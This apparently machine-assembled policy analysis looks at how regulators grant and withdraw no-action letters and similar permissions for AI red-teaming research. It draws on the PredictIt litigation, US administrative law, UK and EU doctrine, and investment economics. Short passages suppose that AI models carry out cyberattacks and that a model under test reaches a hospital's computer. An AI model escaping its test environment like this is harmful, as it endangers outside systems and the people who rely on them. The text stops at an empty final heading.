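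A month later the task force seemed to change its mind. After it met on 12 November, an official who asked not to be named said it had urged agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for 12 months or longer. The official said the old standards for taking action over cyber incidents might be out of date and might deter companies from sharing what they knew. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported this in *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026).

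The administration's public statement was narrower. It mentioned legal protection for operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy firms, that report attacks and weaknesses (Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*), but for AI developers it mentioned only progress on incident-reporting standards. The French trade publication LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) went furthest, describing the task force as encouraging regulators not to crack down on companies whose models carry out cyberattacks. A researcher could not safely rely on any of these versions, because they all describe remarks at a closed meeting.

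The closest thing to an official text is a White House memo issued on 7 December. It directs agencies to "immediately review their existing policies and authorities" on cybersecurity incidents and to encourage companies to share information voluntarily (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). Agencies should propose ways to reduce the liability that reporting can bring, but companies must still fix the flaws they report (Stan, 2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat*). The memo may have grown out of the November advice, but it covers cyber threats in general and is not a special rule for AI developers.

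Independent researchers may benefit from the memo. The Korean journalist 정 (2026), citing Bloomberg in *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진*, writes that the review should cover individuals as well as companies if they report a weakness or an incident to repair or prevent damage. Someone who found a flaw in a frontier model could then tell the government with less fear of a regulator's response. But the memo is a request for agencies to change their policies, not a promise to anyone. Press accounts also differ on whether the 12 months is the agencies' deadline or how long the relief will last, and a team deciding whether to report an incident in 2028 would need to know which.

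The memo is partly a stopgap. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from lawsuits when they share certain information about cyber threats, was due to expire on 11 December. *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that a coalition of 35 industry groups had asked Congress to extend it. The News International's *White House sends urgent message to private sector over cyber threat information* (2026) describes the memo as a temporary fix in case Congress fails to act. The fix could only be partial, because a president can tell agencies to be lenient but cannot stop a private company from suing.

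Leniency of this kind also comes too late to authorise research, because it rewards people for reporting something that has already gone wrong. A prompt report might spare the university team a regulator's penalty after an accident, but the team's lawyers could not use the memo to decide beforehand whether the experiment was lawful.

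## What must an agency show a court when it withdraws relief?

In 2022 CFTC staff withdrew a no-action letter that covered PredictIt, a small political prediction market that a New Zealand university had set up for research. Traders and academics who depended on the market sued, and the case produced the main American ruling on what an agency owes people when it withdraws such a letter.

### The PredictIt case

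Victoria University of Wellington wanted to study, among other things, whether markets predict elections better than polls do. Its market, PredictIt, sells contracts on yes-or-no questions at prices between 1 and 99 cents. A contract pays a dollar if its answer turns out to be correct, so its price is a rough estimate of the event's probability. Anyone offering such contracts to Americans must normally register with the CFTC. In October 2014, the staff of one CFTC division agreed not to recommend enforcement if the university ran the market without registering.

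The CFTC (2022) listed the letter's nine conditions when it withdrew the relief. The market had to be small, not-for-profit and for research only, with at most 5,000 traders in a contract, each putting in no more than $850. University staff had to oversee it without extra pay, fees could cover only basic costs, and advertisements had to disclose that the market was unregulated. More than 140 academics later used the data, according to the complaint attached to *Plaintiffs’ Motion for Leave to File Third Amended Complaint* (2025).

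On 4 August 2022 staff withdrew the letter. They explained the decision in one sentence, saying that the university had not complied with the letter's terms, but did not specify which terms. They also told the university to close any remaining contracts by 15 February 2023, although some of these concerned the 2024 presidential election.

A group of traders, academics and companies, but not the university, sued in Texas that September. After three months the trial court still had not ruled on their request for an injunction, so they went to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas. On 26 January 2023, twenty days before the closing date, the Fifth Circuit ordered the CFTC to let existing contracts trade during the appeal.

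The judges heard arguments in February. On 2 March the agency replaced its earlier letter with one seven pages long. The CFTC (2023) now explained that a for-profit company, Aristotle, was running the market in place of the university's professors and paying a subsidiary of the university. Aristotle charged traders 10% of their profits and 5% of their withdrawals, which seemed to staff more than a small market needed. The market had also listed contracts well outside the agreed subjects of elections and interest rates, including some on Ebola cases, the papacy and the extradition of an accused lion poacher. Staff called all this a preliminary view and invited the university to object. Its lawyers, Nightingale and Barker (2023), replied in April in *Victoria University of Wellington response to CFTC Letter No. 23-03*.

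Some of the CFTC staff's complaints look well founded, since a market on how often a politician tweets in a week is not a market on an election result. But the plaintiffs argued that years of communication with staff supported their reading of the letter, while staff recalled raising the violations repeatedly without effect. The Fifth Circuit did not decide who was right.

The Fifth Circuit ruled for the plaintiffs in July 2023, by two votes to one. In *Clarke v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission*, Judge Duncan (2023) concluded that the withdrawal was probably unlawful because the agency had given no reasons for it. He told the trial court to issue a preliminary injunction, which preserves the existing position until the case is over.

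The lawsuit continued for two more years. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit intervened again after the trial judge transferred the case to Washington. By January 2025 the plaintiffs were alleging that the CFTC's stated reasons were a pretext. Other institutions had cited PredictIt when they asked to offer their own political contracts, and the plaintiffs claimed that this had become a political problem for the agency's leaders.

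The CFTC, by then under new leadership, settled in July 2025. Staff amended the 2014 letter so that an American non-profit with a board of academics could take over the market. The CFTC also dropped the limit on the number of traders and tied the investment limit to the legal limit on donations to a candidate, then $3,500. The non-profit may pay Aristotle to run the market day to day and may offer contracts on a wide range of political questions. Staff therefore approved much of what they had called violations two years earlier.

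Eight days after the amendment, the trial court entered judgment for the plaintiffs. According to PredictIt (2025), the court declared the agency's earlier attempts to close the market invalid and barred any future attempt based on the market's current structure and features. The judgment protects PredictIt much better than a letter could, but it was part of the settlement, so it is poor evidence of how a judge would rule if an agency were still fighting the case.

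In September the CFTC licensed Aristotle to run a regulated exchange and a clearinghouse. Bloomberg Government's *PredictIt Gains CFTC Approval to Launch Regulated Exchange* (2025) reported that Aristotle had been waiting since late 2021. It still needed discretionary relief after it was licensed. Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* records that staff gave the exchange a no-action letter on data-reporting rules in December.

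### Can a court review the withdrawal at all?

The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs how federal agencies make decisions, lets people challenge a "final agency action". Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences.

The CFTC argued that the withdrawal did neither. Staff only make recommendations, and the commissioners decide whether to sue. The agency said that PredictIt was "free to continue unabated" without a letter, and that the commissioners could have sued it even with one.

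Duncan disagreed on both points. The decision was complete because the agency offered no internal appeal. It had legal consequences because, under the CFTC's regulation, the beneficiary of a letter "may rely" on it. He reasoned that the agency had given up some of its freedom to enforce by adopting that wording. He also classed the letter as a licence, because the Act's definition includes any "form of permission" and the university had sought the letter before committing significant resources to the market.

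Judge James Graves dissented. He thought a letter that commits only one division does not complete the agency's decision-making, and that a staff promise not to recommend enforcement is not permission in the ordinary sense of formal consent. He found no case in which a court had treated a no-action letter as final agency action.

Judge James Ho cast the second vote for the plaintiffs, but he admitted that their theory conflicted with rulings in other circuits. He thought the question was close enough to justify a preliminary injunction and saw no need to settle it. *Clarke* is therefore a weaker precedent than Duncan's confident language suggests.

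Ho and Graves cited contrary decisions from the Second, Third and Seventh Circuits, but none of those cases involved someone whose no-action letter had been withdrawn. In the Second Circuit case, pension funds objected to a letter the SEC had given a company whose shares they held. In the Seventh Circuit case, a futures exchange objected to a letter that helped a competitor. The Third Circuit was deciding a dispute between a shareholder and Walmart, and commented in passing that SEC staff letters are not binding.

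The closest contrary ruling is *Soundboard Association v. FTC* (2018), from the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. In 2009, Federal Trade Commission staff had advised that the robocall rule did not cover calls in which a live operator plays recorded clips. Staff withdrew that advice in 2016, and a trade association sued. The court held 2–1 that the withdrawal was not final, because staff could not bind the commissioners and the companies could have asked them for an opinion.

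A plaintiff can usually sue a federal agency either where the plaintiff is based or in Washington, so a research team's chances in court depend partly on where it works. A university in Texas could rely on *Clarke*, but one in Washington would be subject to *Soundboard*. The law journal article *An Inch or a Mile* (2025) describes *Clarke* as a road map for companies that want to challenge informal guidance, though only in one jurisdiction so far.

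Brookings points out that the Fifth Circuit gave weight to the CFTC's binding rule about reliance. An agency would have a better chance of keeping its letters out of court if it left the words "may rely" out of its rules or let applicants appeal to its leaders.

The CFTC's other argument against judicial review relied on *Heckler v. Chaney*, under which judges presume that they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce. Duncan replied that the agency was citing cases in which outsiders wanted it to punish somebody who held a letter. The PredictIt plaintiffs instead wanted to keep a letter in force.

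That distinction was easier to accept because CFTC staff had set a date for closing contracts, which looks much more like an order than a failure to act. The agency's argument would have been stronger if staff had merely announced that they no longer took a position on the market.

Waivers raise fewer of these problems because a waiver commits the agency itself, and the Act's definition of a licence expressly includes a "statutory exemption". A team that could choose between the two forms would be much more likely to get a hearing over a withdrawn waiver.

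### Reasons given at the time

A court that accepts the case then applies arbitrary-and-capricious review, which tests whether the agency's decision was reasonable and reasonably explained. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943) the Supreme Court held that judges may uphold a decision only on the grounds the agency relied on at the time, so the agency's lawyers cannot supply better ones later.

The other leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). A federal safety agency had scrapped a rule requiring either airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars because it no longer believed the belts would do much good. The Court overturned the decision, partly because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. An agency must therefore explain why it is removing a rule, just as it must when making one, and must address obvious alternatives.

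The 2022 withdrawal clearly failed this test. CFTC staff had described three violations to the university's representatives at a meeting that June, but they left these reasons out of the letter. The traders and academics who later sued had not been at the meeting.

Duncan refused to consider the longer letter of March 2023, because the agency had sent it in breach of the court's injunction. He added that it would have failed anyway, because staff had not properly explained why existing contracts could not run until they expired. They had also called further monitoring an unreasonable use of public money without estimating the cost. And they had relied on remarks the plaintiffs' lawyer made in court in February 2023, which could not have been a reason for a decision taken the previous August.

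The court set a demanding standard. The March letter listed specific violations and seventeen examples of contracts outside the agreed subjects, and another court might well have accepted it.

Even under *Clarke*, an agency that loses for lack of reasons can usually decide again and give better ones. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). The PredictIt plaintiffs expected this, and accused the CFTC of wanting to get out of the lawsuit and then try again to close the market. A regulator that gave a research team fair notice, several pages of reasons and a sensible closing date could probably withdraw the team's no-action letter lawfully, even if the team thought the decision foolish.

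### Reliance, and the e-cigarette ruling

An agency that changes an existing policy must also show that it knows it is changing the policy, give good reasons for the new one, and take account of serious reliance interests, meaning what people stand to lose because they acted on its earlier position. The Supreme Court set out this test, known as the change-in-position doctrine, in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009).

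In two later cases, agencies lost after failing to properly consider people who had relied on the old policy. In *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016), the Labor Department had reversed a decades-old position on overtime pay at car dealerships and said almost nothing about the dealers who had built their pay schemes around it. *Regents* concerned DACA, a programme that protected from deportation some people who had come to the United States as children. The Trump administration tried to end it without considering how its beneficiaries had planned their lives around it. In Yale Journal on Regulation's *The Change-in-Position Doctrine After Centro de Trabajadores (D.C. Cir.)*, the lawyer Reed Shaw stresses that officials in *Regents* had to consider this reliance when deciding how to end the programme as well as whether to end it, so they should have considered phasing it out.

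The government argued in *Regents* that, because it had said from the start that DACA conferred no rights, nobody could have relied on the program. The Court replied that the disclaimer might weaken the reliance interests but did not excuse the agency from considering them. No-action letters carry similar disclaimers, so this part of the ruling also helps people who hold them.

The Fifth Circuit cited these cases in *Clarke*, but the Supreme Court weakened that part of its reasoning in April 2025 with *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had refused to authorise flavoured liquids for e-cigarettes. The Fifth Circuit held that the agency had misled the applicants about what evidence they needed, and called this a "surprise switcheroo". The Supreme Court unanimously threw out that ruling. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that a belief about how an agency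 will probably use its enforcement discretion "is not a 'serious reliance interest'" (Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Upholds FDA’s Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes*, 2025).

That sentence came from a narrower context, though read alone it would leave the holder of a no-action letter with no reliance argument. In 2020 the FDA announced which unauthorised products it would act against first, and flavoured cartridges were high on the list. When the agency later refused bottled liquids too, the companies that sold them argued that it had changed course. They had never held an authorisation, and had only inferred from a general statement of priorities that the FDA was less worried about their products. PredictIt's university, by contrast, held a letter addressed to it by name, under a regulation that allowed it to rely on the letter.

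A government lawyer could still make a good reply, that staff who write a no-action letter are describing how they expect to use their enforcement discretion and warn the recipient that they may change their minds. Wiggin and Dana reports that the Supreme Court thought the Fifth Circuit was too eager to read commitments into ambiguous guidance full of caveats. The same criticism fits *Clarke* fairly well. A team with only a standard letter should probably assume that most courts would now give its reliance little weight. A letter under rules like the CFTC's gives the team a better argument, but no court has tested that argument since *Wages*.

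*Wages* leaves the rest of *Clarke* in place. An agency that gives no reasons for withdrawing relief still loses, however little anyone relied on that relief. The protection for licences comes from a statute that was not at issue in *Wages*. The Court also did not need to decide whether withdrawing a staff letter is final agency action, because the case before it concerned a refusal to authorise a product, which is plainly final.

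The Regulatory Review's *Nothing to See Here, Move Along* (2025) criticises *Wages* from the applicants' side. When an agency makes policy through individual decisions instead of regulations, companies have to work out the rules from what they can learn about other people's cases. Researchers are in the same position when they study old no-action letters to guess what staff will tolerate.

An agency might also withdraw a letter because it has changed its mind about what the law means. In *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that an agency need not justify a new reading of a statute if the court finds that the statute unambiguously supports it. If a regulator decided that the law had always prohibited the university team's tests, and a court found that the statute unambiguously did so, the team could not challenge the withdrawal on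 the ground that the regulator had failed to explain its change of view. Shaw argues that the regulator would still have to consider the team's reliance on the letter when deciding how to wind the tests down, wherever the law left it a choice.

### Withdrawing a licence

Licences are specifically protected by section 558(c) of title 5 of the U.S. Code, *Imposition of sanctions; determination of applications for licenses* (2017). Before an agency begins proceedings to withdraw a licence, it must give the holder written notice of the facts that may justify withdrawal, and an opportunity to "demonstrate or achieve compliance". It can skip these steps if the holder acted wilfully, or if "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise".

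Duncan decided that PredictIt's letter was a licence, and so held that the March 2023 letter broke this rule. Staff had invited the university to object to their findings but had not given it a chance to fix the problems. With that chance, the university might have kept its letter by, for example, no longer listing contracts outside the agreed subjects.

A chance to comply would be valuable to the university team, because somebody will probably depart from the agreed plan during a two-year study, perhaps by testing an updated model before telling the regulator. Under section 558(c), the team could return to the old model and continue the study.

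The section also keeps a licence for a continuing activity in force until the agency decides on its renewal, provided the holder applied in time and followed the agency's rules. A team whose two-year letter was running out could therefore keep working while staff considered an extension. Both benefits depend on a court accepting that a no-action letter is a licence, and so far only the Fifth Circuit has done so.

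The exceptions could remove much of this protection. The CFTC might have called the university's conduct wilful, since staff believed the university had listed forbidden contracts for years despite warnings, but Duncan did not discuss this in the opinion. In an AI case, the regulator's lawyers would probably argue public safety first.

The words "requires otherwise" suggest that the safety exception applies only when safety makes the usual steps impractical in the particular case. If danger alone were enough, the holder of an explosives licence would never be entitled to notice. The exception for public "interest" is harder to confine, because an agency can claim that almost anything it does is in the public interest. Each exception removes only the notice and the chance to comply. The agency must still give reasons, because that duty comes from another section of the Act.

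### What a court can give back

The Fifth Circuit granted an injunction partly because money could not repair the harm. Federal agencies are generally immune from damages claims, so the plaintiffs could not have recovered their losses from the CFTC. The court also accepted that the coming shutdown had distorted trading and damaged the academics' data. A safety team could make the same argument about an experiment that had to stop halfway, and it too would be unable to recover costs such as servers from the government.

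PredictIt's supporters waited more than five months for their first court order, and meanwhile the CFTC allowed no new markets. A delay like that would hurt an AI study more than a market on an election two years away, because the developer may replace the model before the court rules.

The plaintiffs could sue without the university because the Act allows a claim by anyone "adversely affected or aggrieved" by an agency's action. The CFTC had argued that only the university, as the letter's beneficiary, could object. If a university would rather not fight a regulator over withdrawn research relief, a doctoral student whose thesis depended on the tests, or a partner laboratory that had paid for equipment, might be able to sue instead.

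Many research teams depend on federal money as well as federal permission, and courts have been less helpful when agencies withdraw the money. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled thousands of research grants, often using form letters with little detail about the specific project. Several judges found the cancellations arbitrary. But in April, in *Department of Education v. California*, the Supreme Court held provisionally that ordinary federal courts probably cannot order an agency to pay a cancelled grant. Such a claim resembles a breach-of-contract claim, which belongs in the Court of Federal Claims, a specialist court for money claims against the government.

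In August the Court applied this to medical research in *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*. It let the agency stop paying the grants while the case continued, but left in place a ruling against the internal guidance behind the cancellations. Researchers could therefore get the guidance struck down in one court and still have to sue in another for the grant money.

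A lawsuit to restore a no-action letter doesn't seek money, so it should stay in the ordinary courts. But if a regulator withdraws the university team's letter and another agency cancels its grant over the same incident, the team would have to sue over the letter in those courts and over the grant in the Court of Federal Claims. A federal statute bars the Court of Federal Claims from hearing a case while another based on substantially the same facts is pending elsewhere, so the team could win back its permission and still have no money to run the experiment.

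Stricter review may also hurt later applicants by leading agencies to write fewer letters. After *Clarke*, the law firm Willkie (2023) shared this concern at Brookings, and the CFTC had made a similar argument in court. Duncan answered that agencies' decisions are legitimate partly because the agencies give adequate reasons for them.

### Legitimate expectations in Britain and the EU

English courts may hold a public body to a clear promise under the doctrine of legitimate expectation. The leading case is *R v North and East Devon Health Authority, ex parte Coughlan* (1999). A health authority had promised a small group of severely disabled patients a home for life, then decided to close the home. The Court of Appeal held that breaking the promise would be so unfair that it amounted to an abuse of power.

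*Coughlan* goes further than American law. The judges weighed the authority's reasons against the unfairness to the patients and decided for themselves which mattered more. In *Clarke*, the CFTC could in principle have won by explaining its decision properly.

But the promise has to be clear, unambiguous and free of relevant qualifications. That test comes from *ex parte MFK Underwriting Agents*, a 1989 case about informal guidance from the tax authority. The court also expected taxpayers seeking such guidance to disclose everything relevant. A university with an American-style letter would meet the disclosure condition, but the promise would probably be too qualified because the staff had reserved the power to change their minds. A British regulator that wanted to give researchers real security would have to omit that reservation or limit it to stated grounds.

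EU law also protects legitimate expectations, and national authorities must respect them when they apply EU rules, including those on AI sandboxes. To rely on this protection, a person must have received precise, unconditional and consistent assurances from an authorised source, and the assurances must comply with the law. This last condition favours sandbox participants, whose written plans have a legal basis in the AI Act, over holders of no-action letters, because courts will not protect an official's promise to overlook a probable breach of the law.

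A serious danger to the public can defeat an expectation in both systems. A sandbox participant would find it especially hard to challenge a suspension imposed for safety reasons, because the AI Act provides for such suspensions from the start.

### A red-teaming letter withdrawn in one sentence

Suppose an American regulator with rules like the CFTC's has given the university team a two-year letter covering red-teaming in which AI models attack the university's own servers. In the ninth month, after the team has bought equipment and hired three specialists, the regulator's staff withdraw the letter. The only reason they give is that the university has not kept to the letter's terms.

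Now suppose staff cite an emergency. They write that a model under test reached a hospital's computer the previous night, attach the network records, and end the relief immediately. They explain why a partial suspension would not be enough, and offer to meet the team within ten days. The table compares the two withdrawals. Its answers are judgements, because no court has decided such a case.

| Question | One-sentence withdrawal | Withdrawal with a stated emergency |
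|---|---|---|
| Is it final agency action? | Probably in the Fifth Circuit, probably not in Washington, uncertain elsewhere | The same, unless staff call the step temporary, which makes it less likely |
| Is it left to the agency's discretion? | Not under *Clarke*, though the regulator's case is better if it orders nothing | The same, but an order to stop testing would make review more likely |
| Did the agency give reasons at the time? | No, so the team wins on this point | Yes, and a court would probably accept them |
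| Did it weigh reliance and alternatives? | No, though after *Wages* the reliance argument is weaker | Yes on alternatives, and safety would outweigh the team's costs |
| Did it follow section 558(c)? | No, if the letter is a licence | It probably didn't have to, because of the safety exception |
| Would a court grant an injunction? | Quite possibly | Very unlikely |

In the first case, the outcome depends almost entirely on finality. If a judge considers whether the regulator's explanation was adequate, the team should win, because the explanation is as poor as the CFTC's was in 2022. But the quality of the explanation won't matter if the judge decides that a staff letter is not reviewable. A team could therefore lose in Washington on the same facts that would let it win in Texas.

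A victory for the team would also probably be temporary. The regulator could write again, identify the broken term and give the team time to fix the problem. If the team had broken the letter's terms and could not fix this, it would have gained some months and perhaps an orderly end to the experiment.

The regulator has a much stronger case in the emergency, even though it acted faster. Judges are reluctant to second-guess an agency's scientific predictions, as the Supreme Court explained in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), a case about nuclear waste. The regulator would have to show that it had looked at the evidence and that its conclusion followed from the evidence, but it would not have to prove that the model would escape again.

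The balance of harms would also be different, because a judge who let the hacking tests resume could enable an attack on a hospital. The CFTC, by contrast, could not point to much danger from a market in which nobody could stake more than $850 on a contract, and relied mainly on the general cost of litigation over informal letters.

The team would have a better chance if the emergency were doubtful. A regulator that wrote only "public safety" would have explained no more than in the first case. It would also have trouble if its own records showed that the affected computer belonged to the university all along. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that the reason was contrived. Such rulings are rare, since judges normally look only at the documents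 the agency relied on and want strong signs of bad faith before they look further.

A real emergency may also end long before the research would have. If engineers find the faulty connection within a week and an outside expert confirms the repair, safety no longer requires the regulator to skip the usual steps. The team could then ask for the chance to show compliance, which section 558(c) normally guarantees. The regulator would reply that it had already withdrawn the letter lawfully and that the team could apply for another. The team would have a much stronger argument if the regulator had only suspended the letter.

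## Does revocable permission discourage researchers from investing?

A court can restore a withdrawn letter only after the research has stopped. The university team has to commit its money much earlier, without knowing how long the permission will last. Economists have a well-developed theory of such decisions, but it mostly concerns investments like factories and oil fields, and there is much less evidence on researchers.

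### Sunk costs, hold-up and waiting

A cost is sunk if a research team can't recover it by stopping. The team could resell ordinary servers, but it couldn't recover the months of wages it paid staff to build an isolated test environment for one experiment. The larger the sunk share of its spending, the more the team loses if permission ends early.

Sunk costs also weaken the team's bargaining position, a problem economists call hold-up. Before construction starts, the team can reject an unreasonable condition and keep its money, but afterwards it will accept almost any condition that leaves the facility worth running. An official who could withdraw permission at will might ask to see every draft paper or ask for free tests, and the team would probably agree. A team that expects this may decide not to build the facility.

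Even a good investment may be worth postponing, as Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck explain in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). Someone who spends money irreversibly gives up the chance to learn more first, and that chance has value. The project's expected return therefore has to cover the value of waiting as well as the project's costs.

### A worked example

Suppose a test facility costs $4 million to build and then produces research worth $1 million a year to the university, which discounts future value at 5% a year. If the facility lasted forever and nobody could withdraw the permission, the research would be worth $1 million / 0.05, or $20 million, leaving $16 million after construction costs.

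Now suppose the authority withdraws permission at a yearly rate λ (the Greek letter lambda). At a rate of 0.10, permission lasts ten years on average, and at 0.25 it lasts four. The chance that it survives for t years is e^(−λt). Research in a distant year therefore counts for less, partly because of the discount rate and partly because the permission may have gone by then. Adding up all the years gives a net value of

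v/(r + λ) − I

where v is the yearly value of the research, r is the discount rate and I is the cost of the facility. At a withdrawal rate of 0.10, this is 1/0.15 − 4, a gain of $2.67 million. At 0.25 it is 1/0.30 − 4, a loss of $0.67 million. The facility breaks even at 0.20, when permission lasts five years on average.

Notice changes the result. Suppose the team may continue for T years after the authority withdraws permission, so that it loses only the research it would have done after that. Research that never stopped would be worth v/r. A dollar due on the unknown day of withdrawal is worth λ/(λ + r) today, and T more years of delay multiply that by e^(−rT). Before subtracting the cost of the facility, the research is therefore worth

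(v/r)(1 − e^(−rT) · λ/(λ + r))

With two years' notice and a withdrawal rate of 0.25, this comes to $4.92 million, which is $0.92 million more than the cost of construction. The facility now pays for itself, even though the authority withdraws permission just as often as before. The table shows the net value, in millions of dollars, for other combinations.

| Yearly withdrawal rate | No notice | Six months' notice | Two years' notice |
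|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.67 | 3.00 | 3.94 |
| 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 1.52 |
| 0.25 | −0.67 | −0.26 | 0.92 |
| 0.50 | −2.18 | −1.73 | −0.45 |

PredictIt's university had about six months' notice. At a rate of 0.25, this facility would have needed about ten months' notice to break even.

Hold-up does damage even if the authority never withdraws permission. At a withdrawal rate of 0.10, conditions that cost the team $400,000 a year would eliminate the entire gain.

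Suppose instead that an election is one year away, and the winner is equally likely to end all such permissions immediately or to make them permanent. If the team builds now, it is certain to get a year of research and has an even chance of keeping the facility for good. That plan is worth $6.49 million after costs. Waiting, and building only if the permissions become permanent, is worth $7.61 million, so the team should wait even though building now would be profitable. But the delay leaves everyone else at risk for another year if the tests would have found a dangerous capability in a model that people were already using.

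### What the calculation omits

The facility in the example never wears out, which exaggerates the value of secure permission. AI hardware and test methods become outdated quickly. If the facility also became obsolete at a yearly rate of 0.10, it would break even only if the withdrawal rate were 0.10 or lower. But the example also assumes the team can resell nothing. At a withdrawal rate of 0.25, the team would break even if it could recover a fifth of what it had spent.

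The example also assumes that research has value from the first day, but a two-year study may produce little until the end. The chance that permission survives for two years is 82% at a withdrawal rate of 0.10 and 61% at 0.25. A doctoral student might reasonably refuse to risk a thesis on a 61% chance, because a student usually has only one project and can't spread the risk over many as a large investor can.

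In practice, withdrawal rates rise around elections and after accidents, and they depend partly on how the team behaves. Authorities sometimes restore permission they have withdrawn. A different agency may also stop the work by cancelling the project's grant.

Nobody knows how often permissions for AI research would be revoked, because too few have been granted to estimate a rate. Examples from finance vary widely. PredictIt's no-action letter lasted almost eight years before staff withdrew it, whereas the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2025 policy on no-action letters lasted about four months.

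Finally, the formula counts only the research's value to the university. It leaves out the benefit to the public if the team finds a serious flaw, and the harm to outsiders if a model escapes. The owner's profit or loss therefore doesn't determine whether a facility is worth building or too dangerous to allow.

### Evidence from British finance

An ideal study would compare researchers whose permissions were similar except that some were easy to withdraw and others were secure. The four cases below each measure or illustrate part of the problem, but none makes that comparison.

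The best-measured case is the sandbox that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority runs for companies with new financial products. Companies entered it in five groups between November 2016 and April 2019, so *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) could compare companies already in the sandbox with others that would enter later. Its main sample had 56 companies, followed from 2014 to mid-2019.

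Companies raised about 15% more capital after they entered the sandbox, or roughly $700,000 each over two years. Their chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, compared with an average of 6.1%. The estimated increase in capital was almost the same when 54 of the companies were matched with 158 similar ones that never entered. About 75% of the sandbox companies were still operating in early 2022, against 60% of the matched ones.

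Companies raised nothing in most quarters, so the 15% estimate depends on how the statistical method treats zeros, although the researchers report that other methods gave similar results. Entry was also not random, because the regulator chose companies it considered innovative. Investors may have treated its choice as a seal of approval. But companies whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less, which suggests that the regulator's guidance itself helped.

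The study supports the idea that legal uncertainty discourages investment, and this probably applies to AI research too. It provides no evidence that revocable permission has the same effect. Investors still put money in when the sandbox tests lasted only six months, but they were funding products that a company might sell for years under a permanent authorisation. The university team has nothing to sell after its tests, so a short permission is worth less to it.

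### Patented mice and unenforced rights

The second case concerns academics directly. DuPont, the chemical company, controlled patents on two methods of engineering laboratory mice, Cre-lox and Onco. Academics had to buy costly licences and report to DuPont every year, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016). DuPont also claimed rights over later discoveries made with the mice, a clear example of hold-up. In 1998 and 1999 it signed agreements with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, that dropped those claims for academics. After that, a researcher could get the mice with a one-page form and a small fee.

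*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2008) examined 2,223 papers that had introduced new mice, about a tenth of which were covered by the agreements. It compared how often later papers cited the covered papers and the rest, before and after the change. Citations to the covered papers rose significantly. Most of the increase came from people or institutions that had not cited the paper before, and the new work used many keywords that nobody had previously linked to that mouse. The published version of the study (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) found no fall in the number of new mice scientists created once others could use them so freely.

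This finding applies well to the terms on which AI companies give outsiders access to their models. Strict terms may leave well-connected researchers free to continue familiar work while keeping out newcomers with odd ideas, who are useful for finding unexpected failures. The finding applies less well to official permission. The agreements cut the price, the paperwork and the legal threat at the same time, so we can't tell from the study how much the threat mattered. An engineered mouse also poses much less danger to other people than a model that can hack.

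Most of the comparison group consisted of "knock-out" mice, made by a method that was also under patent, but the patent's owner, the University of Utah, didn't enforce it. Scientists made 2,171 of the 2,638 mice in the sample this way, even though the university's tolerance promised them less than a no-action letter would. The method may have been popular for purely scientific reasons, but its wide use still counts against the claim that researchers will build only on secure rights.

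### Stem cells and dangerous viruses

In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still work on newer lines if they raised private money and set up a separate laboratory with its own staff and equipment. The limit discouraged some scientists, including Fred Gage of the Salk Institute, a research centre in California. "I would say that I'm limiting my effort in this field," he said in The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*.

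Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, used citation records to compare American research output after the policy with what they would have expected without it. Output was 35 to 40% lower than expected, mainly between 2001 and 2003. The later recovery came from elite American institutions and from Americans who worked with foreign partners.

The size of the fall in output is a poor guide to AI research because Bush restricted money, not legal permission. Furman and colleagues noted in an earlier version that the same policy provided the first federal funding for the field. Output therefore fell short of expectations, but it may not have fallen below what scientists would have produced with no federal money. The pattern of recovery is more relevant. Small institutions often can't duplicate a laboratory or find a partner abroad, as rich ones can. If permission for hacking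 tests became unreliable, AI developers and a few wealthy universities would probably carry on while smaller independent teams dropped out. Losing those teams would matter even if total research barely changed, because developers have an interest in the results.

The fourth case involves dangers closest to those of AI safety research. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the American government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to spread among mammals. It also asked scientists to halt existing work voluntarily while experts reviewed the risks. According to Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, the pause initially stopped 21 projects. The agency later exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a new review procedure.

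With so few projects, it is hard to estimate how much research the pause prevented or whether it put people off the field. But it shows that a temporary measure can last for years, since the government took more than three years to finish its review, longer than the university team's whole study. In May 2025 an executive order again suspended funding for dangerous work of this kind, so a virologist who had restarted in 2018 faced a second halt within eight years.

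The case is also an imperfect comparison. Privately funded scientists could continue, and the government stopped paying because it feared an accident, which is a better reason than a change in politics. The exceptions suggest that officials can separate the more useful or less risky projects from the rest, but a team planning its budget can't assume that its own project would be exempted.

### Britain's access to unreleased models

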